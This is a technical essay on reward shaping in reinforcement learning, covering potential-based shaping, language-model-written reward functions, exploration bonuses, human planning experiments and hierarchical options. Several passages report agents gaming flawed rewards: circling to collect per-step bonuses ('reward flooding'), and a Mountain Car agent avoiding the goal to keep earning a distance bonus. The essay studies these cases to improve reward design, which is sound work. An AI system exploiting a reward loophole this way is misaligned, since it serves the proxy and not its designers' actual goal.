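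The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if the designer cut it off at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past that state. Grześ earlier proposed setting the last bonus to zero instead, but that isn't enough, because a misleading difference in potential can occur one step earlier.

The rule can make the final step look unattractive. Suppose the designer sets Φ along the straight path to the number of steps completed, so it rises from 0 at the start to 4 next to the goal. The potential at the goal must be 0, so the last step carries a bonus of −4, which cancels the agent's earlier gains.

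*ELLA* (2021) describes a compromise for agents that receive a bonus for each relevant subtask. It gives the bonus at most once per subtask instruction in each episode, so the agent can't collect more by looping, and subtracts the bonuses at the end of a successful episode. The bonuses remain in failed episodes, which would otherwise all return zero and teach the agent nothing about partial progress. They therefore have to be small enough that a failed episode never scores higher than a successful one.

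Designers may also want to improve the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the bonus has the form

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where the subscript is the time at which the agent reached each state. The agent then loses on departure exactly what it gained on arrival. If the program instead scores both states with the newest potential, each step leaves a remainder of Φₜ(s) − Φₜ₊₁(s). The total then depends on where the agent was when the potential changed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving its potential throughout training. But Bahrpeyma finds that the theory offers little guidance on how changing bonuses interact with neural networks, or with algorithms that store old experience and learn from it again.

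Potentials that score actions as well as states lower the value of each action by a different amount, so the agent also has to add the current potential back before it compares actions. A 2015 method for turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential omitted this correction because its potentials all started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, tested the method on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agents did not settle on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The corrected version found it, but learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged, uses the advice to influence which actions the agent tries, and gradually reduces that influence to zero.

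Many bonuses don't come from a potential. Giving a bonus only once keeps the agent from looping to collect it again, but the bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose the direct route reaches a prize of 10 at time 5 and a detour reaches it at time 9. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 9.5 and the detour 9.1. A one-time bonus of 1 for passing a landmark on the detour at time 2 raises the detour's value to 10.1, which makes it the better route.

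This bonus can be made potential-based only if the state records whether the agent has passed the landmark. The potential is then 1 from the moment the agent passes it until the run ends. The agent gains 0.99 points at the landmark, loses 0.01 on each later step and loses 1 on the last step. These gains and losses add up to exactly zero when discounted back to the start.

If a task ends when the agent reaches the goal, a fixed bonus for every step lets the agent collect more by arriving later. The bonus is harmless if the run never ends, because every policy then collects the same amount.

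### Reward functions written by language models

Language models that write reward functions make similar mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description and asked it to write a shaping reward as a short program. They used PPO to train agents on nine MiniGrid tasks (small grid puzzles with a sparse reward) and four simulated robot tasks. Each MiniGrid agent trained for 3,000 episodes, with ten runs per condition.

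The model wrote the function once in one condition and could revise it up to three times in another. Before each revision, it saw the results of a 500-episode test, with warnings about likely faults. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes for five of the MiniGrid tasks.

| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
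| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most in DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where agents rarely succeeded without it. In the other three tasks, it barely helped or made the agents perform worse.

One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, earning 0.02 points per step forever is worth 2 points, while MiniGrid normally gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding". The other common fault was misreading the interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

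The choice of function affected success much more than chance in training did. Wang and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey-8×8 with every combination of five functions and five random seeds. Differences between functions accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%.

It is less clear that revision itself produced the gains. When the model saw only the success rate and average reward before revising, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common faults, without warnings about the model's own function, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%.

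Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test, giving three models this kind of guidance and a full description of the interface before their first attempts at both tasks. None of the six differences between first attempts and revised functions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and 84.2% on the two tasks with its first attempts, and 99.9% on both after revision. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model about common faults in advance.

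The automatic warnings can also do harm. One warning appears when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. When Wang and colleagues removed it, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though each condition had only three runs. They suspect that false alarms had prompted unnecessary changes. In two robot locomotion tasks that don't define success, the warning appeared every time and the model removed useful parts of its reward.

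### Shaping for agents that are still learning

The original theorem concerns which policy is best in a given MDP. An agent that is still learning also benefits from gathering information, and a score for its current position can't measure that benefit. Designers therefore often add rewards for exploration, but these can also trap the agent. An agent rewarded for surprising observations may get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, while one rewarded for accurate predictions may stare at a blank wall.

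In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) treat learning itself as an MDP whose state includes everything the agent has observed so far. The value of a state is the reward the agent could expect from its current position with only its initial knowledge, plus however much its observations have added to that. Watching the television gives the agent plenty of new observations, but they add no value because they don't help it get more reward.

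A potential can then depend on the whole history h, and the bonus becomes

F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

Lidayan and colleagues prove that only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm, the one that earns the most reward on average, including while it learns. They tested this with a training program that searched for good ways to learn. In each task, an agent had ten pulls to split between two levers. One lever paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent didn't know which was which.

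To discourage needless switching, the researchers set the potential to the number of pulls on the first lever to give a reward. With this potential, the program found good agents sooner and still settled on the best strategy. When the number of pulls was itself the bonus, the program produced agents that kept pulling that lever, even if it was the worse one.

The problem with final states returns in ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains one policy over many episodes. Setting the potential to zero after each episode would penalize the agent for knowledge it still has. Lidayan and colleagues instead require a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit. After enough training, it can therefore rise by no more than some small amount ε. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of the best under the real reward.

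One test used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. Agents given a bonus based on this potential tried more levers than agents without it and still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. A bonus for varied choices, which doesn't meet the condition, made agents switch back and forth between the rewarded lever and the others.

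A harder test used Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope. Each step costs 1 point until the car reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. The researchers trained agents with PPO and compared three bonuses:

- A reward for distance from the bottom of the valley made the car climb higher early in training, but it later avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus.
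- Potential-based shaping with the same distance as the potential preserved the best policy but didn't help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this was because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back.
- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, didn't penalise rolling back. Agents with this bonus learned to reach the goal sooner.

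### Preserving the best plan doesn't make it easier to find

Bahrpeyma separates two questions about shaping: whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original, and whether the shaped task is easier to solve. The theorem settles the first question, but results on the second apply only to particular methods.

Potential-based shaping can't improve the choices of an agent that already plans perfectly, because it leaves the ranking of complete plans unchanged. Grześ shows that it may also have no effect on some learning agents. One example is R-max, an algorithm that explores by treating unfamiliar states as if they had the highest possible value. If those states have zero potential, R-max explores as it would without shaping, however informative the other potentials are. If promising unfamiliar states have higher potentials, R-max explores them first, and it keeps its theoretical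 guarantees as long as no unfamiliar state has a negative potential.

For other learners, the potential acts as a first guess. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potential to set its initial value estimates. A good guess can greatly reduce the experience the agent needs, while a bad one takes time to unlearn. The theorem holds whether the guess is good or bad, so even a potential that rises away from the goal leaves the best policy unchanged.

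Some agents never recover from a poor start within their training time. *RECREG* (2026) tested automatically generated potential-based rewards in a gridworld with safety rules. One algorithm became slightly less stable and settled on a suboptimal policy. A second ended up with the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. With a cycle-based shaping method instead, the first algorithm reached the best policy and the second became safer and better at the task. These results come from a single gridworld, so they don't show how often potential-based shaping fails in this way.

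The theorem also doesn't apply to a planner with limited lookahead. If the planner stops after d steps, the sum in the proof stops there too and leaves γᵈΦ(s_d), the discounted potential of the last state the planner considers. The bonus can therefore change the planner's choice, for better or worse depending on the potential.

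## Can better-designed rewards make up for short-sightedness?

A well-designed reward can reduce how far ahead an agent needs to plan. If the reward for each step already reflects that step's long-term value, an agent that looks one step ahead makes the same choices as one that looks a thousand steps ahead. But someone has to estimate those values, and a bad estimate can make an agent with limited resources perform worse than if the reward had been left unchanged.

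### Shaping as an estimate of the rest of the run

With potential-based shaping, a planner that looks d steps ahead gives each plan this total:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_{d−1} + γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

The planner can't change its starting state, so only the rewards and γᵈΦ(s_d) affect its choice. An ordinary depth-d planner uses zero in place of γᵈΦ(s_d). Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, proves that shaping is equivalent in this respect to a standard technique in game-playing programs, which search a few moves ahead and then add an estimated value for the position they reach.

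With Φ = V*, the estimate is exact and one step of lookahead is enough. In the fork example with the prize 5 steps away and γ = 0.99, V* is 9.51 at the fork, 9.61 after the first step of the walk and 0 once the run has ended. The shaped reward for starting to walk is 0.99 × 9.61 − 9.51 = 0, and for taking the point it is 1 − 9.51 = −8.51, so an agent that maximizes only the next reward now walks. The same holds in any MDP. By the Bellman equation, the best action has an average shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one whose size is the long-run reward lost by taking it.

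A poor potential can mislead a planner that would have reached the prize without it. Suppose the prize is only 2 steps away, so a planner that searches to depth 3 finds it and scores walking at 9.8. The fork also has a third branch, an endless empty corridor, and the designer wrongly gives every state in the corridor a potential of 12 and all other states 0. Searching three steps into the corridor, the planner scores that branch at 0.97 × 12, or about 11.6, so it takes the corridor and never reaches the prize.

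The shaping theorem still holds in this example. Entering the corridor earns a bonus of 11.88, and each later step loses 0.12. Over an endless walk, the discounted losses also add up to 11.88, so a planner with unlimited foresight would value the corridor at zero and take the prize. The depth-3 planner counts the bonus but only the first two losses.

### How much does an error in the potential cost?

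Suppose Φ differs from V* by at most ε in any state. A planner of depth d discounts this error by γᵈ, so its score for each action is off by at most γᵈε. It may overrate one action and underrate another, and so choose an action that is up to 2γᵈε worse than the best. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to

loss ≤ 2γᵈε / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 9 at depth 1, 3.5 at depth 10 and 1.2 at depth 20, while the largest possible return is 10. Lookahead and a good potential can substitute for each other, because halving the error in Φ lowers the bound as much as looking about 7 steps further ahead.

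The bound is much weaker for patient agents. At γ = 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 99 at depth 1 and 90 at depth 10, out of a possible 100. But the bound assumes the worst mistake at every step, and many errors don't change any choice. At the fork, a one-step planner chooses to walk if the potential of the first step is above about 1.01. The true value is 9.61, so the designer could underestimate it by more than 8 points without changing that choice. If a run never ends, adding the same constant to the potential of every state doesn't affect the planner's choices either, because they depend only on differences in potential between states.

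### Giving a limited agent a different goal

Potential-based shaping keeps the designer's goal and makes it easier to follow. Sorg and colleagues go further and argue that a limited agent should often have a different goal from its designer. For an agent without limits, one reward function can both measure success and guide choices. For a limited agent, the designer can keep one reward for scoring and look for another that produces the best score:

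R* = argmax over R of E[designer's return when the agent acts on R]

Sorg calls this the optimal reward problem. It resembles bounded optimality, except that the designer varies the agent's reward instead of its whole program. If the candidates include the designer's own reward, the best candidate does at least as well as that reward.

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on their foraging task, in which a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm. The alternative rewards added a bonus for doing something the bird hadn't done lately. If c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, the bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0.5 after 2 steps and 0.95 after 20.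 For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weights on worms and novelty, then counted the worms eaten over 200,000 steps.

The novelty bonus helped most at intermediate depths. At depth 0, the bird acts at random whatever its reward is. At depths 8 and 9, it can see a route to the worm from anywhere, and the designer's reward is already the best one. In between, when the bird is too far from the worm to see a route, the bonus makes it search the corridors systematically instead of at random. At some depths, a bird with the best mixture did at least as well as a bird with the designer's reward that looked two steps further ahead.

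The bonus made a much larger difference when the bird couldn't see the worm until standing on it. This bird planned to unlimited depth, so it was limited by missing information rather than short lookahead.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 9 |

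With the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than it ate when moving randomly. This is probably because its model recorded where it had eaten, so the bird kept returning there, but the next worm never appears in the same place. The unbounded agent in the table remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The best internal reward gave the bird a rough substitute for that memory. That reward weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, even though the designer wanted only eating.

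The reward that helps depends on the agent's limitation. For the bird whose sensor couldn't distinguish between the two positions in the dark room, the researchers added a penalty for being in places where its model often made wrong predictions. The bird then took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the designer's reward and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room. The same reward weights also worked in another grid, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. They raised its rate from 0.0335 to 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 from weights chosen for that grid.

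Limited experience can also make a different reward worthwhile. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on an agent that learned by trial and error in a small grid with two boxes. Closed boxes normally contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life.

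The best reward function rewarded eating, but also made opening a box more rewarding than most other things a hungry agent could do, so the agent practised with the empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. The agent learned to run back and forth between the two boxes. With the best reward function that rewarded only eating, the agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close again, which took 10 steps on average and was slower than walking to the other. Some reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't always stop to eat.

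Finding these rewards took a lot of simulation. Sorg later developed a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is acting, by estimating how each change would affect the designer's score. In a similar foraging task with hidden worms, the method improved results at every planning depth tested, though only slightly at depth 1. Birds that kept the designer's reward did worse with deeper planning than at depth 1.

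### When V* is not the best potential

If a planner's only limit is its depth, no reward can improve on shaping with V*. But many planners also sample only a few of each action's possible outcomes, as the planner of Kearns and colleagues does, and this causes errors at every level of the search. The planner takes the highest of several noisy averages, so it tends to overestimate. Each extra level repeats this mistake, and a potential corrects only the last level.

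Sorg showed this in a five-by-five maze with eight pits, where falling into a pit sends the agent back to the start and one move in five goes sideways. The planner sampled only two outcomes per action. With the exact V* at the end of its lookahead, it did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, because the value after one step was correct and looking further only added noise. Rewards that weren't restricted to the potential-based form did better than learned potentials at every depth tested, and came close to optimal behaviour.

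Unrestricted rewards have this advantage because they can depend on the route. If two plans start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps, potential-based shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount. An unrestricted reward can favour the plan that stays away from pits, where the planner's estimates are least reliable.

A reward that offsets a limitation without using a potential lacks the theorem's guarantee, and may become harmful once the limitation is gone. The bird that earns most of its reward from novelty would still do so after its designer gave it better eyes, and would probably eat less than a bird with the same eyes and the designer's reward. A designer who expects to upgrade the agent therefore has a reason to prefer a potential, even if another reward works better today.

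### People stop planning at a large loss

People also cut their planning short, and certain rewards make them stop sooner. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 people to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost a known number of points. Participants had to plan sequences of 2 to 8 moves that would earn the most points. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

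The participants tended to stop evaluating a plan as soon as it reached a large loss. Losing 70 points and then winning 140 is worth 70 overall, but to someone who stops thinking at the loss, it looks like −70. In the group with losses of 140, this shortcut didn't lose them any points, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the group with losses of 70, it lost them a lot of points, yet they were just as likely to stop. They could accept a large loss in a three-move problem, but often avoided it when the same three moves came at the end of a longer one.

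Dislike of losses doesn't fully explain this behaviour. Huys and colleagues estimated that people weighed a loss about 1.4 times as much as a gain of the same size, but a model with this weighting fitted the choices better when it also included a tendency to stop planning at large losses. A model of full lookahead predicted 77% of choices, while the best model, which included this tendency, predicted 91%.

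People with more symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop thinking through a plan when they reached a loss, although none of the participants had a diagnosis of depression. A later study, *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, found the same shortcut but no difference between depressed and healthy participants.

### Incentives that carry the plan

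Shaping should help someone who plans in this way, because it moves the later gain onto the step with the loss. A later experiment turned the six boxes into six cities and asked people to route an aeroplane between them for profit. After every flight, there was a one-in-six chance that the round would end, which is equivalent to γ = 5/6. The analysis covered 186 people in four groups, who saw different payoffs on the flights but whose performance was always measured by the original payoffs:

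- The first group saw the original payoffs, and had to plan four flights ahead to find the best route.
- The second saw payoffs shaped with V*. The best flight out of every city showed the same small gain and the alternative showed less, so one step of planning was enough.
- The third saw payoffs shaped with a rough potential, based on the distance to the most profitable city. They had to plan two or three flights ahead.
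- The fourth saw a bonus of 50 for each flight towards that city, with no penalty for flying away from it.

The median score was −18.75 points per round with the original payoffs and +5.00 with the V* payoffs. The rough potential also improved scores, by somewhere between 3 and 24 points, but it helped less than V*. The one-way bonus didn't produce a significant improvement. Like the bonus that kept the bicycle circling, it rewarded progress without penalizing going back, and it made a bad short cut look better than the best route. A smaller one-way bonus might not have had this effect, so the result doesn't show that every incentive the theorem doesn't cover will fail.

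How the incentives were presented also mattered, because they didn't help much if players had to do arithmetic at every step. In a second experiment with 316 people, stars next to the flights conveyed the information from V*. When the stars showed the bonus separately, players had to add it to the payoff themselves, and they did no better than players without stars. When the stars showed the sum, the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 per round to a gain of $0.17.

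### Points against procrastination

The same method can in principle stop the present-biased agent from putting off its task forever. That agent halves the value of everything after today, and its task requires effort worth −1 on the day it is done and brings a reward of 1.5 the next day. Suppose the agent also receives 1.5 points on finishing and loses them when the real reward arrives. Doing the task today is now worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Doing it tomorrow is worth half as much and never doing it is worth nothing, so the agent does it today. The points gained and lost cancel out, but the agent gains them on the same day as the effort. This works only if the agent values points as much as the reward they stand for.

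A to-do list experiment tested better-designed rewards with 111 people. They had ten days to complete five writing assignments and received a $20 bonus only if they finished all five. Some of them saw points for each assignment, based on how much closer it would bring them to the bonus and how unpleasant other people had found it. Of these participants, 85% finished all five, compared with 56% of those who saw no points or the same number of points for every assignment. Seeing equal points made no difference compared with seeing none.

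The calculated points helped mostly at the beginning, when 87% of the people who received them completed a first assignment, compared with 60% of the others. After that, the points hardly mattered, because about 95% of everyone who completed one assignment completed them all.

A follow-up experiment gave people ten assignments in two projects of similar length, one worth $20 and the other $1. Some people saw points proportional to the length of each assignment, which did not reflect the difference in value, and 42% of them worked on the $1 project. Of the people who saw no points, 33% did. Of those who saw points based on long-term value, which were negative for the $1 project, 11% did.

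The evidence that points help people finish valuable work is weaker. In the follow-up, 42% of people completed the $20 project with value-based points and 35% did without points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can also learn from negative points which project to avoid, so part of the effect may come from this advice rather than the reward. Plain written advice would have been a useful comparison.

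### Who works out the potential?

Shaping with V* may seem to help only when help is unnecessary, because a designer who has V* has already solved the planning problem. A computer could solve the flight game completely because it had only six cities and twelve flights, but no designer could do the same for a problem as large as backgammon.

But the agent that acts doesn't have to calculate the potential itself, so shaping can give it the result of a long calculation that it couldn't have done. A computer can solve a problem overnight and build the answer into the payoffs for a person who has a few seconds to choose. A designer can also do the calculation once for an agent that will make the same kind of choice millions of times.

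An approximate potential is often much easier to find than V*. In the flight game, a potential based on the distance to the most profitable city left out most of the payoffs, but it still shortened the planning people had to do. A designer can also solve a simplified version of the task, such as one without obstacles, and use its values as the potential for the real task. Errors in the potential matter less if the agent can look a few steps ahead.

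For an agent that learns, the potential only has to be a first guess, as Wiewiora's result implies. The reason is easy to see in Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s,a) for each action in each state. One learner receives the shaping bonus and starts with zeros in its table. Another receives no bonus and starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. When both go through the same step from s to s′, they correct their estimates by a fraction of these errors:

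with the bonus: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

without it: r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so the learners' tables differ by exactly Φ(s) throughout learning. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the same action has the highest value in both tables. The equivalence weakens the objection, because a designer can make a first guess at V* without solving the problem. It also limits what shaping can offer, since the designer could get the same effect by setting the table's initial values.

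Bahrpeyma warns that this equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, in which changing one estimate also changes others. It applies to agents that store their estimates in a table and choose by comparing the actions available in a state, such as those that usually take the best action and occasionally a random one.

In 2003, Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong proposed a reason why a rough potential can reduce learning time so much. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. As Bahrpeyma describes their result, if this horizon is short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the task rather than of the whole MDP.

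At the fork, the reward horizon for a prize 5 steps away is 6 decisions without shaping and 1 with V*. A potential that is accurate only near the prize would give a horizon in between. In the flight game, the number of flights people had to consider also fell, from four without shaping to two or three with the rough potential and one with V*. Considering one flight fewer halves the number of routes to compare, so there are 16 routes with four flights and 2 with one. A potential can be quite inaccurate and still shorten the horizon, as long as good actions usually lead to higher potential than bad ones.

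### An exact potential that did not reliably help

If a long reward horizon were the main obstacle, an exact potential should make almost any task easy to learn. Wong and Campajola (2026) tested this in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, using a financial game whose equations give the best trading rate and V* in every state. A broker takes orders from clients and decides at each of 5,000 steps how fast to trade on the open market. Trading fast is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes. One client has private information about the price, and the others place orders at random.

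They trained the broker with PPO. With V* as the potential, the expected shaped reward for each trade is

−k × (chosen rate − best rate)²

where k is a positive number that depends on the time. The reward is highest at the best rate and falls as the broker moves away from it, so one step of feedback contains everything the broker needs to know.

Shaping didn't reliably improve the results. Wong and Campajola trained five brokers with it and five without, in matched pairs, for 4 million steps each. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14), and shaping was better in three of the five pairs. The study's ordinary PPO brokers fell about 6 to 7 points short of the exact solution, so a gain of 1.57 would leave most of that shortfall. But with only five pairs, the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit.

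The network was probably not the obstacle. In a simpler version of the game, without the random orders, a network of the same design learned to copy the best trading rates directly. When it controlled the broker, its typical error was about 2 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 5.5 for PPO. With random orders, PPO's error rose to about 20.

A more likely cause is the critic, the part of PPO that estimates the value of each state. Wong and Campajola used it to compare pairs of trading rates in 120 situations and checked the results against simulations of the rest of the game. The critic's estimates favored the same rate as the simulations 52% of the time, about what chance would produce. The estimates distinguished good situations from bad ones, but not a good trade from a slightly worse one. These tests were on brokers without shaping, so they don't show whether shaping improved the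 comparisons.

The formula for the shaped reward also describes an average. The actual reward after each trade depends on where the market moves next, and shaping increased the step-to-step variation in reward by about 75%. When PPO evaluates a trade at the study's settings, it gives substantial weight to what happens over roughly the next hundred steps, not only to the trade's own reward. Over that many steps, most of the bonuses cancel, as they do in the proof of the shaping theorem, while the effects of later trades and market movements accumulate. This may explain why a reward that would be ideal for a myopic agent helped PPO so little. Wong and Campajola did not test this directly by training the broker only on each trade's own shaped reward.

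Deep reinforcement learning is also sensitive to changes that, in theory, don't affect which policy is best. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked. In the broker game, multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five training runs.

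## Does splitting a long task into shorter stages solve the problem?

Splitting a long task into stages can make it much easier to learn but doesn't guarantee a good plan. An agent may finish each stage as fast as possible and still take a poor route overall, because the quickest way to end one stage can make the next one longer.

### Options and subtasks

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined such a stage formally in the late 1990s and called it an option. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. At the fork, "walk to the end of the path" is an option that counts as one decision however long the path is, so a planner that can choose it finds the prize by looking one step ahead.

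The Bellman equation stays the same except that, for an option that takes N steps, the agent adds up the discounted rewards earned along the way and multiplies the value of the state where the option stops by γᴺ instead of γ.

Options can greatly reduce the number of plans an agent has to search. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of 60 steps has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences. If it instead chooses between two ten-step options six times, it has only 64 sequences to compare, but it can't find the best plan if that plan isn't among them.

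Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, split a simulated taxi's job into subtasks. The taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four places and drops them off at one of the same four. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 20 for a delivery. The "get" and "put" subtasks both call on a third, "navigate". Driving to a given place doesn't depend on whether the passenger is on board or where they want to go next, so navigation has only 100 cases to learn (25 squares times 4 targets), compared with 500 states for the whole task. The taxi can use what it learns about navigation in both "get" and "put".

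The MAXQ method splits the value of each choice in the same way:

Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)

V(a,s) is the reward the agent expects while subtask a runs, starting from state s. C(i,s,a) is the discounted reward it expects afterwards, until the larger task i is complete. Neither term includes reward received after i ends.

### The nearest door

This cut-off can make an agent take a longer route than necessary. Suppose a room has two doors and every step costs 1 point. The nearer door is 3 steps away, with 10 more steps from there to the goal. The other is 5 steps away, with 2 more to the goal. An agent whose subtask is only to leave the room compares −3 with −5 and takes the nearer door. It then follows the best route from there and reaches the goal in 13 steps, when the other door would have taken 7.

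Dietterich calls this kind of solution recursively optimal. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) defines it as one in which each subtask is locally optimal, given the optimal policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best of those the hierarchy allows, so an agent following it leaves by the door that gives the shortest total trip. That policy may still not be the best possible. If a window leads straight to the goal but the subtask ends only at a door, no policy within the hierarchy will use the window.

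More computation or a higher discount factor won't help the agent in the room, because the cost of the remaining trip isn't part of its subtask. The designer has to restore that information in some form.

One fix is to make each door a separate subtask and let the top level choose between them. It then compares 3 + 10 for the first door with 5 + 2 for the second, and picks the second. Another is to give the subtask the agent's next destination as an input, which the MAXQ framework allows. But the agent then has to learn how to leave the room for every possible destination, so it loses some of the saving that made the taxi's navigation subtask attractive.

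The designer can also add a pseudo-reward, which in Dietterich's definition scores each state where a subtask can end. The second door is 2 steps further away, so its score must be more than 2 points higher than the nearest door's. The true difference is 8 points, so a rough estimate can be enough. The pseudo-reward has the same role as the potential at the end of a planner's lookahead. Without it, any agent that earns rewards for subgoals can make the same mistake, including a language-model agent.

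### Fewer value updates

An agent can also shorten the chain of updates it learns through without using subgoals. Many agents use temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of each state towards the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Information about a reward T steps away has to pass back through T updates. Each update relies on a partly wrong estimate, so errors can build up.

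An n-step return uses n recorded rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ maxₐ Q(sₙ,a)

The chain now has about T/n updates. If each update adds an error of at most 0.01 and there is no discounting, a 4,096-step chain with one update per step can accumulate an error of about 41. With n = 64, the chain has 64 updates and the total error is at most 0.64.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states, and in each one the right action moves the agent forward while the wrong action sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end. The researchers trained the DQN algorithm with one-step and 64-step returns on locks with 256 to 4,096 states.

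As the locks got longer, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of the other version. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's value estimates were much less accurate, and its errors grew with distance from the end. An agent can therefore have a low training error even when its long-range estimates are badly wrong. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower updates to the training targets made little or no difference.

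The 64-step version had favourable data. Each of its recorded segments contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, whereas ordinary recordings mix the two. Park and colleagues gave each version the type of data that suited it best, so the test compares their best performance.

### Four robot tasks and a billion transitions

The main experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out for itself. Park and colleagues chose four simulated robot tasks:

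- moving eight cubes into place with a robot arm;
- solving the puzzle Lights Out by pressing 20 buttons with a robot arm;
- solving the same puzzle with 24 buttons;
- walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

The dataset for each task contained up to a billion transitions (single steps from one state to the next), 1,000 times as many as a typical dataset in this field. Scripts generated the data by carrying out random tasks, such as picking up a random cube and moving it somewhere else. The agents then had to reach five specific goals per task. They received exact positions instead of camera images, so that poor vision couldn't explain a failure.

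None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and none ever succeeded with the eight cubes. Adding more data often stopped helping well before the methods reached full success. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the recordings were good enough to learn from.

Enlarging the networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, didn't solve the problem either. Some results improved somewhat, but performance often levelled off or got worse. The largest network took eight days to train. Park and colleagues also tried other network designs, learning rates and batch sizes, among other changes. Some of these helped in the maze, but none worked across all four tasks.

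They then shortened the horizon in two ways. N-step returns shortened the chain of value updates, with n set to 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. A hierarchical policy shortened the distance each decision had to cover, with a high-level policy choosing a subgoal n steps ahead and a low-level policy choosing the actions to reach it. Even with perfect value estimates, learning which immediate action suits a distant goal can be much harder than learning how to reach a nearby subgoal.

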